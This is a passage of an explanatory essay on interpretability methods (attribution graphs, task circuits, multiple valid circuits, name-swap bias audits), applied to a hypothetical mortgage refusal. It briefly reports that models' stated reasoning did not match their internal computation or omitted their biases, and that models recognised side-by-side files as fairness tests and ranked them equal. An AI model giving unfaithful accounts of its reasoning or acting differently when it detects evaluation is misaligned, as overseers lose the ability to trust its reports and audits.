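The published case most like a decision about a person is medical. Lindsey and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and tests showed mildly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and proteinuria (protein in the urine), both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

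The prompt did not contain the word "preeclampsia", but features for it were active. Some responded most strongly to the word itself, others to the condition's symptoms or to general discussions of it. In the graph, features for the patient's condition fed into these features. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure, while the pain, headache and liver results contributed less. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other symptoms that would help confirm the diagnosis, including vision problems and protein in the urine.

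A second group of features represented disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which can also cause pain in that part of the abdomen. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its other symptoms switched off. The model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder trouble, as though the model had fallen back on that diagnosis.

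This is good evidence that the model used the diagnosis as a step between the facts and the answer. A doctor could see from the account that the model gave liver results little weight, and ask whether that was sensible. However, this is a textbook case, and the researchers stress that the diagram covers only part of what was active in the model. They found other cases less clear, including one in which the model suggested asking about chest pain.

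A model's stated reasons don't always match how it reached its answer. After answering, Claude wrote that the symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia, which agrees with the graph. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. The graph for that sum instead showed two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the total and the other working out its last digit. A lender that asked its model why it had refused Dana couldn't tell whether the explanation was accurate without also examining the model's internal computation.

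### How much a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among the successes. The estimate comes from one model and prompts the researchers chose, so it can't be used to predict how often the method would work on mortgage applications. Still, researchers can move on to another example when a graph makes no sense, while Dana needs an explanation of her own application.

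Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph the error nodes account for. *Completeness* is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that comes from features or words instead of error nodes, with more weight on the more influential nodes. The stricter *replacement score* is the share of the total influence on the answer that traces all the way back to the words of the prompt instead of to an error node.

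Suppose a graph is a chain of three links, and at each link an error node supplies a tenth of the input. Completeness is 0.90, but only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73 of the influence comes from the words. The gap between the two scores widens as chains get longer.

The researchers report scores for one example graph, made with the small research model's largest transcoder, which has 10 million features. The graph traces how the model completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". Completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so about two-fifths of the influence on that word came from sources nobody could interpret. With separate transcoders for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37.

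Those scores are for unpruned graphs. Pruning with the default settings lowers them further because the discarded nodes then count as errors. In another example, an acronym for an invented security group, the default settings left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. Keeping 236 nodes raised it to 0.87. There is no right number of nodes to show an applicant, since a graph small enough for her to follow explains less than a larger one.

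Error nodes are the biggest problem when the text is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled letters and capitals. The model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. A loan applicant who writes in broken English, or whose scanned letter comes out garbled, might get a worse explanation than someone who fills in the form neatly. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a lender would need to before promising every applicant equally good explanations.

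The links can also be wrong. To test how well the corrected replacement imitates the original, the researchers disturbed both in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in exactly the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4 (0 is a perfect match). The differences grew considerably over the following layers. Short stretches of a graph are therefore more reliable than long ones, so the step from "short time in job" to "income may stop" is more reliable than a chain of steps through ten layers.

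In another, more encouraging test, they switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later features over a few layers. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. A graph is therefore a fair guide to which links matter most, even if its exact numbers are unreliable.

Someone also has to read the graph. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can usually get the overall picture within one or two hours, and that testing it takes more time. That may be reasonable for a disputed refusal, but hardly for thousands of routine ones. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe graphs as "execution traces" in a report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39 without showing how it adds in general. Likewise, Dana could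 not learn from her graph whether the model treats other people with seven months in a job the same way.

### Why the model chose the letter B

Dana's invented graph makes the method look better than it is. Her model has to choose between two lettered options, and Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs explain very little about choices in this format.

Researchers asked Claude in what year the Second World War ended and offered the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Claude answered B. The graph traced this answer to features for the letter B in the list of options, which raised the score for saying "B". This is true, but it doesn't explain why the model drew on option B rather than A or C. Attention patterns determine that, and the method can't explain them because it takes them as given. If Dana got a graph made this way, it might show only that the model answered B because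 the prompt contained a B.

The researchers looked further and found three features that marked the correct option. Their interventions showed that these features were important, but the graph had not connected them to the answer. It remained unclear how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention. An attention head gives every earlier position a score, and the scores determine how much it copies from each. The score depends on two lists of activations, one at the position doing the looking and one at the position it looks at. If researchers rewrite both lists as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

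score = a₁b₁w₁₁ + a₁b₂w₁₂ + a₂b₁w₂₁ + … + terms for offsets and errors

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the feature activations at the position the head attends from, and b₁, b₂ and so on are those at the position it attends to. The weight w₁₂ measures how strongly the head responds when the first feature is active at the first position and the second feature is active at the second.

In Dana's case, a feature for "choose an option" might have an activation of 2.0 at the last token. A feature for "fitting answer" might have an activation of 1.5 on the option "deny" and 0.5 on "approve". With a weight of 0.4, the score is 2.0 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 for "deny" and 2.0 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 for "approve". If these were the only two scores, the softmax would give 69 per cent of the attention to "deny" and 31 per cent to "approve".

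Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge, so that they could look for the cause of attention in the heads that mattered. For the question about the war, fairly few heads carried the information from option B to the answer. These heads tended to attend to whatever the model had marked as correct, especially when the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to another option shifted the model's choice.

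That explains how the mark steers the answer, but the researchers could trace the mark itself only a little further back, to features for 1945 as the end of the war and for the question's mention of that event. Beyond that, error nodes hid the links between the words. The origin of the mark matters most to Dana. She would learn that the model had marked "deny" as the fitting answer, and perhaps that her loan or her job had something to do with it, but not how they had led to the mark.

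Claude correctly answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow, and "No" for red. One set of attention heads responded when the colour suited the fruit, and another when it didn't. The researchers had expected Claude to work out a banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the input to these heads was enough to turn "Yes" into "No". The same heads helped the model check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

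A mortgage model might work similarly, checking whether "deny" suits an application like Dana's without estimating her risk. If so, a lender would mislead her by writing that the model had "assessed her risk as too high", and the lender couldn't notice the mistake without the attention links.

The extension also has drawbacks. To track individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with autoencoders at every layer, so the links through the MLPs are no longer linear and may be harder to interpret. A high score for one position matters only relative to the scores for other positions. The method reports the negative contributions that keep a head from attending to the others, but so far people have to pick out the important contributions by hand.

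### What was missing from the application

A graph normally includes only active features. Sometimes, however, the explanation for an answer is that a feature was inactive.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin, a person they had made up, plays. The model apologised that it could find no record of him. The graph showed a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default when someone asks the model a question. When they asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for well-known people and questions with known answers suppressed this group, and the model answered "Basketball". When they activated those suppressing features in the question about Batkin, the model named a sport, apparently at random.

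Suppose the lender's model has learned to refuse unless the file contains favorable evidence, and that a feature for "proof of savings" would lower the gap by 1.5. Dana enclosed no bank statement, so the feature is at zero. With one, her gap would be −0.3 and she would get the loan. The graph has no node for savings, because a feature at zero sends nothing to any other node. At best it includes something like "insufficient evidence", fed by the general wording of the prompt, just as Batkin's graph included "can't answer". Dana would learn that the model refuses by default, but not that proof of savings would have changed the decision.

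For many applicants, the most useful thing to know is whether something missing from their application affected the decision, because a missing document is easier to fix than a low income. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point out that attribution graphs generally explain why a model gave its answer, but not why it didn't give a different one.

Ameisen and colleagues' remedy is to compare pairs of prompts, such as the questions about Batkin and Jordan, and concentrate on features that are active in at least one of the two. A feature that is strong for Batkin and weak or inactive for Jordan then stands out. They point out that this requires some idea of what to look for, since tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt. A lender would have a better idea than they did, because only a limited number of documents can support a mortgage application. Without using a graph, the lender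 could add each document to Dana's file in turn, run the model again and see which ones change the gap. A graph would be useful afterwards, if the lender wanted to know why a bank statement made such a difference.

### Graphs built from the model's own neurons

Many of these difficulties come from the transcoder. Training one takes a lot of computing. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. Everything the transcoder misses ends up in error nodes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether researchers need a transcoder at all.

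Neurons had seemed a poor choice because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons also put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring the output of the whole MLP, where the neurons' signals are already mixed. Using the activations of individual neurons instead made the required circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed most of the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features.

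Their main test was grammatical. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, had to continue phrases such as "The parents" with "are" and not "is". As with Dana, the quantity of interest was the difference between two logits. To see whether a set of neurons was enough to produce it, they set all the other neurons to their average values and calculated

faithfulness = (result with only the circuit intact − result with everything averaged) / (result of the full model − result with everything averaged)

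If Dana's gap were 1.2 in the full model, 0.2 with every neuron set to its average across all applicants, and 1.1 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness would be (1.1 − 0.2)/(1.2 − 0.2) = 0.9. The researchers also set the circuit's neurons to their averages and left the rest unchanged. They call the resulting score *completeness*. Unlike the attribution-graph measure of the same name, it should be close to 0, which means that little of the effect remains without the circuit. About 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both measures.

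They also put the question about Dallas to Llama. Automatic tracing found 257 important neurons, and they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". Strengthening or suppressing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. Llama's neurons and Claude's transcoder features showed much the same sequence of steps, which makes it less likely that the steps are an artifact of either method.

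The labels are still awkward. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". These neurons' roles make sense within this question, but an applicant who saw similar descriptions next to her refusal would be baffled. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their method also holds attention fixed, so it does not solve the problem with lettered options.

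Later work suggests the finding extends beyond one model. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of similarly sparse computation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger model, where short descriptions of neurons could be used to predict their strong activations. A lender with access to the weights could therefore trace Dana's refusal without first training a transcoder, and her graph would no longer contain an unexplained −0.5 from an error node. It would probably contain a few hundred neurons instead, and someone would have to work out what they had in common.

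## Task circuits: the rule a model follows across applicants, and whether there is only one

Suppose Dana hears that Omar, another applicant, has also been in his job for seven months and got his loan. His application matches hers, except that he asked for only 60 per cent of his home's value, so "loan high relative to property value" stays at zero. Without its +1.4, his gap is −0.2, and the model outputs A. The model may have counted seven months against both of them, with his larger deposit making up for it. Or "short time in job" may never have become active for him, perhaps because his letter gave a starting date instead of a number of months. Dana's attribution graph can't show which happened, because it describes only her application.

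The difference matters because a reason applies to everyone in the same position. If seven months in a job is a reason to refuse Dana, it counts against Omar too, even if something else outweighs it. A lender that gives Dana this reason commits itself to a rule, and she can ask whether it applies that rule to other applicants.

Researchers look for a rule inside a model by measuring the effects of its parts over many inputs and keeping the parts that matter on average. These parts form a task circuit. But a feature that raises the gap by 0.8 for half of all applicants and lowers it by 0.8 for the other half has an average effect of zero, so the circuit could omit it even if it changes the decision in many individual cases.

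### A biography classifier that relied on gender

The best worked example is about jobs rather than loans. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the activations of a very small language model, Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their short biographies. They deliberately trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly and the training labels didn't show which of the two the classifier was supposed to detect.

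They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It got the profession right 61.9 per cent of the time, but its answer matched the person's gender ("professor" for a man, "nurse" for a woman) 87.4 per cent of the time. Because the four groups are the same size, these two figures show who suffered from the errors. Let c be the percentage of correct answers for male professors and female nurses, and i the percentage for female professors and male nurses:

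(c + i) / 2 = 61.9

(c + 100 − i) / 2 = 87.4

This gives c ≈ 99.3 and i ≈ 24.5. The classifier was almost always right about people who fitted the pattern in its training data, but it misclassified about three-quarters of those who didn't.

To find the circuit, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on several sets of activations in every layer. They then approximated what switching off each feature would do to the classifier's performance:

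effect ≈ (0 − activation) × average slope

The slope is how fast the result changes with the feature's activation, and they measured it at ten points between the actual activation and zero. For Dana's "short time in job", an activation of 2.0 and a slope of 0.35 would give −0.7, which matches the earlier table. They added up each feature's effects over all the tokens of a biography, averaged the totals over many biographies, and discarded the features with small averages, which left 67 features.

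The researchers then examined each of the 67 features by hand, looking at the passages that activated it and the words it affected, and judged 55 to be unrelated to the profession. One of those 55 activated on words about women in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. Among the features they kept, one activated on "RN" and "nurse", and another on passages about science and academia.

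Switching off the 55 features had a large effect:

| Classifier | Profession correct (%) | Answer matches gender (%) | Profession correct in the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Switched off, then retrained on the original biographies | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced biographies from the start | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

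By the same equations, accuracy for female professors and male nurses rose from 24.5 to 84.5 per cent. Accuracy for male professors and female nurses fell from 99.3 to 92.5 per cent before retraining. Some people in this second group had been getting the right label only because of their gender.

The human judgements did at least as well as the alternative the researchers tested, which used the balanced biographies to pick the 55 features in the circuit that did most to make the answers match gender. Switching those off gave the same overall accuracy, 88.5 per cent, but lower accuracy for the worst group, 62.9 per cent. The researchers abandoned a version that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Volunteers rated the most influential features 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability on average, against 36.0 for neurons. However, the volunteers were machine learning researchers,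 and a nurse or a mortgage applicant might well give lower scores.

### What a misclassified person could have learned

A recruitment site using this classifier might list a male nurse as a professor. He might learn from an account of his case alone that his first name and the word "he" had counted towards "professor". He would learn from the circuit that the classifier relies heavily on signs of gender across all biographies. The tests would also show him that it mislabels about three-quarters of male nurses and female professors, and that switching off 55 features corrects most of these errors. He could then complain about a systematic fault instead of a single mistake, and he could name a remedy.

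The circuit still wouldn't prove why the model labeled him a professor. The researchers found it using the training biographies, none of which described a male nurse. The results on the balanced set make it likely that gender explains his label too, but to confirm that, somebody would have to run his biography again with the 55 features off. If the model still answered "professor", the cause might be a sentence about the students he supervises.

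Later work suggests that the circuit was also incomplete. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts and raised accuracy in the worst group from 76.0 to 88.5 per cent without retraining. The new features accounted for some of what the original autoencoders had left in error nodes, so a man shown the first list of gender features would not have seen all of them.

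The experiment has since become a standard test of autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated the procedure and scored it as

score = (accuracy after switching off − original accuracy) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data − original accuracy)

For the figures in the table, this is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86, so switching off the features closed most of the gap. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for autoencoders, includes a version that also covers Amazon reviews. In these automated tests, the researchers know from the start which signal they want to remove. Marks and colleagues designed their method for people who don't know, such as a lender that suspects its model has picked up something improper but can't say what.

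### How researchers test a circuit

Researchers can test a circuit the way Arora and colleagues tested their neurons. They keep only the circuit and check that its faithfulness is close to 1, then remove only the circuit and check that little of the effect remains. A circuit that included the whole model would pass both tests, so the circuit's size also matters.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares circuit-finding methods on the same models and tasks. It measures the faithfulness of each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them. The main score is the average distance between faithfulness and 1 across these sizes, so 0 is best.

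Random circuits scored about 0.7. The best methods scored 0.03 or less on simple arithmetic and on choosing between two names. The task closest to Dana's was answering multiple-choice science questions. On the harder set of these, the best score with Llama 3.1 8B was 0.18. That is much better than a random circuit, but the circuit behind a mortgage decision is presumably harder to identify than the one behind a school science question.

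A good score doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right connections. To check this, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5, the best method scored 0.81. A method that removes connections one at a time and measures each effect exactly scored only 0.28. This method is slow, so the researchers had to use fewer examples for it. They also point out that the effects of removing single connections may not predict the effect of removing several at once.

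The result also depends on what researchers put in place of the parts they remove. Mueller and colleagues take the replacement values from a second input, and stress that this choice largely defines the task. If a lender compares Dana's application with one that says "seven years" instead of "seven months", it will find a circuit for length of employment, whereas a comparison with an application to borrow 60 per cent of a home's value will reveal a circuit for loan size. Both circuits may be accurate, so neither should be described as the only circuit behind the refusal.

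The benchmark also tests whether a model follows a particular sequence of steps. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues proposed that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. They copied the activity that supposedly represents the position from one question into another and checked whether the model chose the letter at the new position. On the easier science questions, a method trained to find the right direction in the activations predicted the result 84 to 88 per cent of the time at the best layer. Using sparse autoencoder features gave 67 to 70 per cent, which was lower than using the model's untransformed activations. Readable features may not be the best way to find the steps of a rule, even if they are the easiest to show an applicant.

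For this part of the benchmark, the researchers also left out every question the model had answered wrongly. Someone who disputes a refusal usually thinks the model got it wrong, so there is least evidence about the kind of case she needs to understand.

### Does the same circuit recur from one applicant to the next?

A circuit describes one rule for all applicants only if much of it appears in each applicant's case. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five models and six tasks, with 1,000 examples per task. For each example, they listed the 10% of the model's parts that had the most influence. They defined the task circuit as the parts on at least half of these lists.

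When the parts were large components (attention heads and whole MLPs), a typical task circuit covered 88.6 per cent of the list for a single example. But these circuits were barely specific to their tasks, since removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. With single neurons, that gap was 29.4 points, but the task circuit covered only 3.9 per cent of a typical list. Features from sparse autoencoders, which the researchers tried on one model, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples.

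In the mortgage case, an account in terms of large components might hold for both Dana and Omar, but it might also hold for someone who asks the model to add two numbers. An account in terms of features might be specific to lending, but Omar's list might lack most of the features on Dana's.

Circuits with different parts can still follow the same rule, however. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a simple copying task. The model saw five random words followed by a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and had to supply the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits. Circuits for rare words looked different from those for common words and were larger. Yet connections that appeared only in the circuit for one group of words also improved performance on the other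 groups. In every model except the smallest, a core that most groups shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two different rules, depending on a cue in the text. In these models, the tests showed that the circuits differed in what they did as well as in how they looked. The researchers did not test for differences between features inside a component, and Dana's labels would come from those features.

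A lender could use this method. If the circuit for salaried applicants looks different from the one for self-employed applicants, the lender should run each circuit on the other group before concluding that the model treats the two groups differently. If each circuit works as well on the other group as on its own, the difference between the circuits probably comes from the extraction method.

### Many circuits that pass the same tests

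Differences between groups of inputs are only part of the difficulty. Even for the same model and task, more than one circuit can pass the same tests.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. They listed the possible circuits, ran each as if it were the whole network, and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a simple logical step, such as AND or OR, that agreed with its activations. On average, each circuit had about 536 such interpretations.

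They also worked in the other direction, writing down two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where changing a step had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for both algorithms.

Suppose a small network flags an application if it contains exactly one of two proofs of income, a payslip or an employer's letter. On one reading, the network checks whether at least one proof is present and whether both are, and flags the application if at least one is present but not both. On another, it checks for a payslip without a letter, or a letter without a payslip. Both readings give the same result for every application. An applicant who sent only a payslip would learn from the first reading that her proof was incomplete, and from the second that the letter was missing.

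Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the two layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, which is mildly encouraging because language models do many tasks. But every network still had more than one interpreted circuit. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

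These networks are tiny. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same problem in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". After finding one circuit, the researchers searched for another, penalizing every connection reused from the first. Each circuit had to perform the task with all other connections set to zero.

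The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both produced the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of the connections found in either. When the researchers removed either circuit from the model, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, roughly the rate for guessing between two names. On other common tasks, pairs of successful circuits shared between 5 and 11 per cent of their connections.

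The second result is odd if the circuits are independent, because removing the first leaves more than 90 per cent of the second in place, yet the model fails. Either the few shared connections matter a great deal, or the leftover parts of the model interfere. There is some evidence that the shared connections matter. The researchers found a set of three connections that reached 86.7 per cent accuracy on its own. Removing any one of them from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31 per cent.

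Even these three were not always necessary. When the researchers removed all three from the circuits already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3 per cent, and when they banned them and searched again, they found no circuit for the whole task with an accuracy above 80 per cent. But when they split the task by the order of the names and searched for each order separately, they found circuits that worked well without the three.

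### Two valid accounts of one refusal

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. If the output is roughly a sum of many contributions, a great many subsets will add up to nearly the same total, and small differences won't change a decision that isn't close. Even 40 features have more than a trillion subsets.

A variation on Dana's case shows how two accounts can both pass. Suppose "steady income" had contributed −1.2 instead of −0.9, so that her gap was +0.9, and suppose the lender tests two candidate circuits:

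| Circuit | Gap with only this circuit | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| Loan high relative to property value | +1.4 (deny) | −0.5 (approve) |
| Short time in job, formal letter | +1.0 (deny) | −0.1 (approve) |

Each circuit is enough to produce the refusal, and the refusal disappears without it. They have nothing in common. (A task circuit would have to pass these tests for many applicants, but the arithmetic is the same.)

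Dana would conclude from the first circuit that she should borrow less. After seeing the second, she might wait until she has been in her job longer, and she would learn that the wording of the lender's own text had counted against her. She would have good reason to complain about that, but she would never hear of it if the lender stopped at the first circuit. A lender could even deliberately search for a convenient account. Chen and colleagues used a penalty to avoid connections they had already found, and it would work just as well for avoiding a feature that the lender would rather not mention.

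In this case the conflict is easy to resolve, because both circuits are parts of one sum and the lender can show her the whole sum. The payslip example is harder because the two readings describe different steps, and a longer list of features would not show which steps the network takes.

### What to do about rival accounts

Méloux and colleagues suggest first saying what an explanation is for. If Dana wants to know what to change, the lender can test each account's advice by running the model on a changed application, and she may not care if two different changes would both work. If she wants to know whether the model treated Omar by the same rule, the account has to predict results for applicants the researchers didn't use to build it. This reply seems right to me, but it makes the lender's choice of purpose important, and Dana should have a say in that choice.

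Another reply is to keep only what the valid circuits share, which works well when their differences are mostly noise. Bayat Makou and colleagues found such a shared core, and *CIRCUS* (2026) reports using 25 different settings to prune the results of a single attribution run. Connections that survived all 25 had about 70 times the average influence of those that survived only one. A lender could do this with little computation, and it would protect Dana from an account that depends on one arbitrary setting.

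This approach works less well when researchers look for alternative circuits. Chen and colleagues found 20 circuits for the task with the two names, with an average accuracy above 99 per cent. Together the circuits used 7,382 connections, of which only 11 appeared in all 20. In the variation on Dana's case, the two circuits share nothing, so the approach would leave her with no explanation.

Researchers could also choose the simplest account, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is enough reason to reject an account, and in their experiments this criterion did not narrow the candidates to one. In Dana's case, choosing the simplest account would favour the one-feature circuit over the two-feature one, and so hide the effect of the wording.

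Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a longer list of criteria in *Evaluating Explanations*, partly in response to a case in which two groups of researchers explained the same model with contradictory mechanisms. Besides simplicity, they put most weight on whether an explanation predicts new observations and whether it is hard to adjust after the fact. "The model considered your overall profile" fails the last test badly, since a lender could say the same to Omar, while "Seven months in a job adds 0.7 to the gap" is much easier to prove wrong.

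Finally, one can accept a circuit that is useful even if it isn't the only one possible. Marks and colleagues made their classifier fairer using a circuit that showed them which features to switch off, and they confirmed on the balanced biographies that this had worked. A useful circuit would also be enough for Dana if she wanted the lender to repair its model, or wanted advice on her next application.

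One valid circuit is not enough to show an applicant that a factor played no part in her result. If she suspects that her postcode counted against her, and the lender produces a valid circuit without the postcode, another valid circuit might still include it. To answer her, the lender would have to search for circuits that use the postcode and test directly whether changing or removing it affects her result.

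## Race and sex: telling apart what a model represents, what it uses and what changed the outcome

A postcode matters to Dana partly because it can indicate race. Suppose she is Black, thinks her name or address revealed this, and asks the lender whether her race counted against her. She might want to know whether the model represented her race, whether her race influenced the score, or whether she would have got the loan if her race had been different. A true answer to one of these questions can mislead her about the others.

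### Three claims and the evidence for each

A model *represents* an applicant's race if someone could work it out from the activations. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations for some texts and tested on others. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, trained probes on three open models to tell whether a statement was about Asian, Black, Latino or Native American people, and the probes were right about 75 per cent of the time. But a probe can succeed on information the model doesn't use. For example, a model that can repeat Dana's name must hold it somewhere, and the name hints at her race whether or not it affects the answer.

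Her race *influenced* the score if removing or replacing the information about it would have changed the logit gap. To test this, the lender has to change either the application, usually by swapping the name, or the activations, and then measure the gap again.

To show that Dana *would have been approved*, the lender needs a change that takes her gap below zero. Her gap is +1.2, so removing an influence of 0.2 would not have changed the decision. An applicant at +0.1 would have been approved without the same influence. This evidence has to come from the applicant's own file, not from an average.

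If race changed the outcome, it must have influenced the score, and the activations must have differed too, since identical activations give identical logits. But activations can differ by race without affecting the score, and race can influence the score without changing the outcome.

Swapping a name changes a signal of race and leaves everything else in the file alone, including an address or a school that may send the same signal. Names are also a thin signal. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, point out that they carry hints of social class as well, and that a model may show no effect because it failed to pick up the cue. A single swap is therefore a poor test. The lender could instead run Dana's file under ten names common among Black Americans and ten common among White Americans, with results like these (the numbers are invented):

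| Names | Lowest gap | Highest gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common among Black Americans | +0.9 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| Common among White Americans | +0.7 | +1.3 | +1.0 |

Dana is refused the loan under every name on the list. The group averages differ by 0.2, but names within each group differ by 0.5 or more, so the lender would need to test more names or more files to tell whether race had any effect. For an applicant whose gaps were all 1.1 lower, some names in each group would lead to approval and others to refusal.

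### Equal approval rates and 22 different decisions

Tripathy and Buckmann ran the name test on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score band, income, loan and county, but one had a name associated with White Americans and the other a name associated with Black Americans. Gemma approved 27.27 per cent of the White-named applications and 27.13 per cent of the Black-named ones.

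These rates come from 409 and 407 approvals. In 22 pairs, the model approved the same person under one name but not the other. It approved only the White-named application in 12 of these pairs and only the Black-named one in 10. Tossing a coin 22 times would produce a split at least this uneven 83 per cent of the time, so there is no sign that the model favoured either group overall.

That is little comfort to a Black applicant in one of the 12 pairs, because the same application got a loan under a White-associated name. But the pair doesn't prove that race made the difference. It compares only two names, and a second White-associated name might also have led to refusal.

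Résumé screening shows why a changed decision needs to be compared with a baseline. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models summarise synthetic résumés under eight names, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. They also ran every case twice under the same name. When a new name changed the tone of the summary's evaluative sentence by an unusually large amount, a rerun under the old name did so too in 72 to 88 per cent of cases. Most of these summaries were already unstable, and the name was only one of the things that could change their tone.

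When two models then scored candidates from that evaluative sentence alone, the differences between groups were negligible. But with a pass mark of 6 out of 10, about 9 per cent of the possible pairs of names for the same résumé produced different decisions under one model, and about 10 per cent did under the other. An auditor who compared only group averages would have missed these differences.

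Dana's lender always takes the higher logit, so a rerun under her own name should give nearly the same gap. Her baseline is how much the gap varies among names from the same group. Changing other irrelevant details also gives a useful comparison. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports that swapping demographic cues changed 2.2 per cent of decisions, and swapping cues about authority changed 5.8 per cent.

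Many studies disregard individual cases by design. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) counts an attribute as an influence only if significantly more pairs change in one direction than in the other, so 12 changes one way and 10 the other would not count. This standard suits a search for systematic preferences, but a model could reverse hundreds of decisions because of a name and still pass if the reversals balanced out.

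The researchers tested seven models on up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications and found some systematic preferences that the models' written reasoning mostly left out. Five of the models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 points more often than those with a majority one. The researchers use "bias" to mean only a consistent shift, and leave open whether any of these effects amounts to discrimination.

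Newer models may be more even-handed. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests, although there may be effects too small for the study to detect.

In their study, when a request set four copies of one file side by side under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. They also did so when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent when the researchers had disguised the comparison among files of varying quality. This suggests that a lender would learn little from showing its model two versions of Dana's file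 at once, and should submit each separately, as an ordinary application.

### A difference that could reverse decisions, and whether it did

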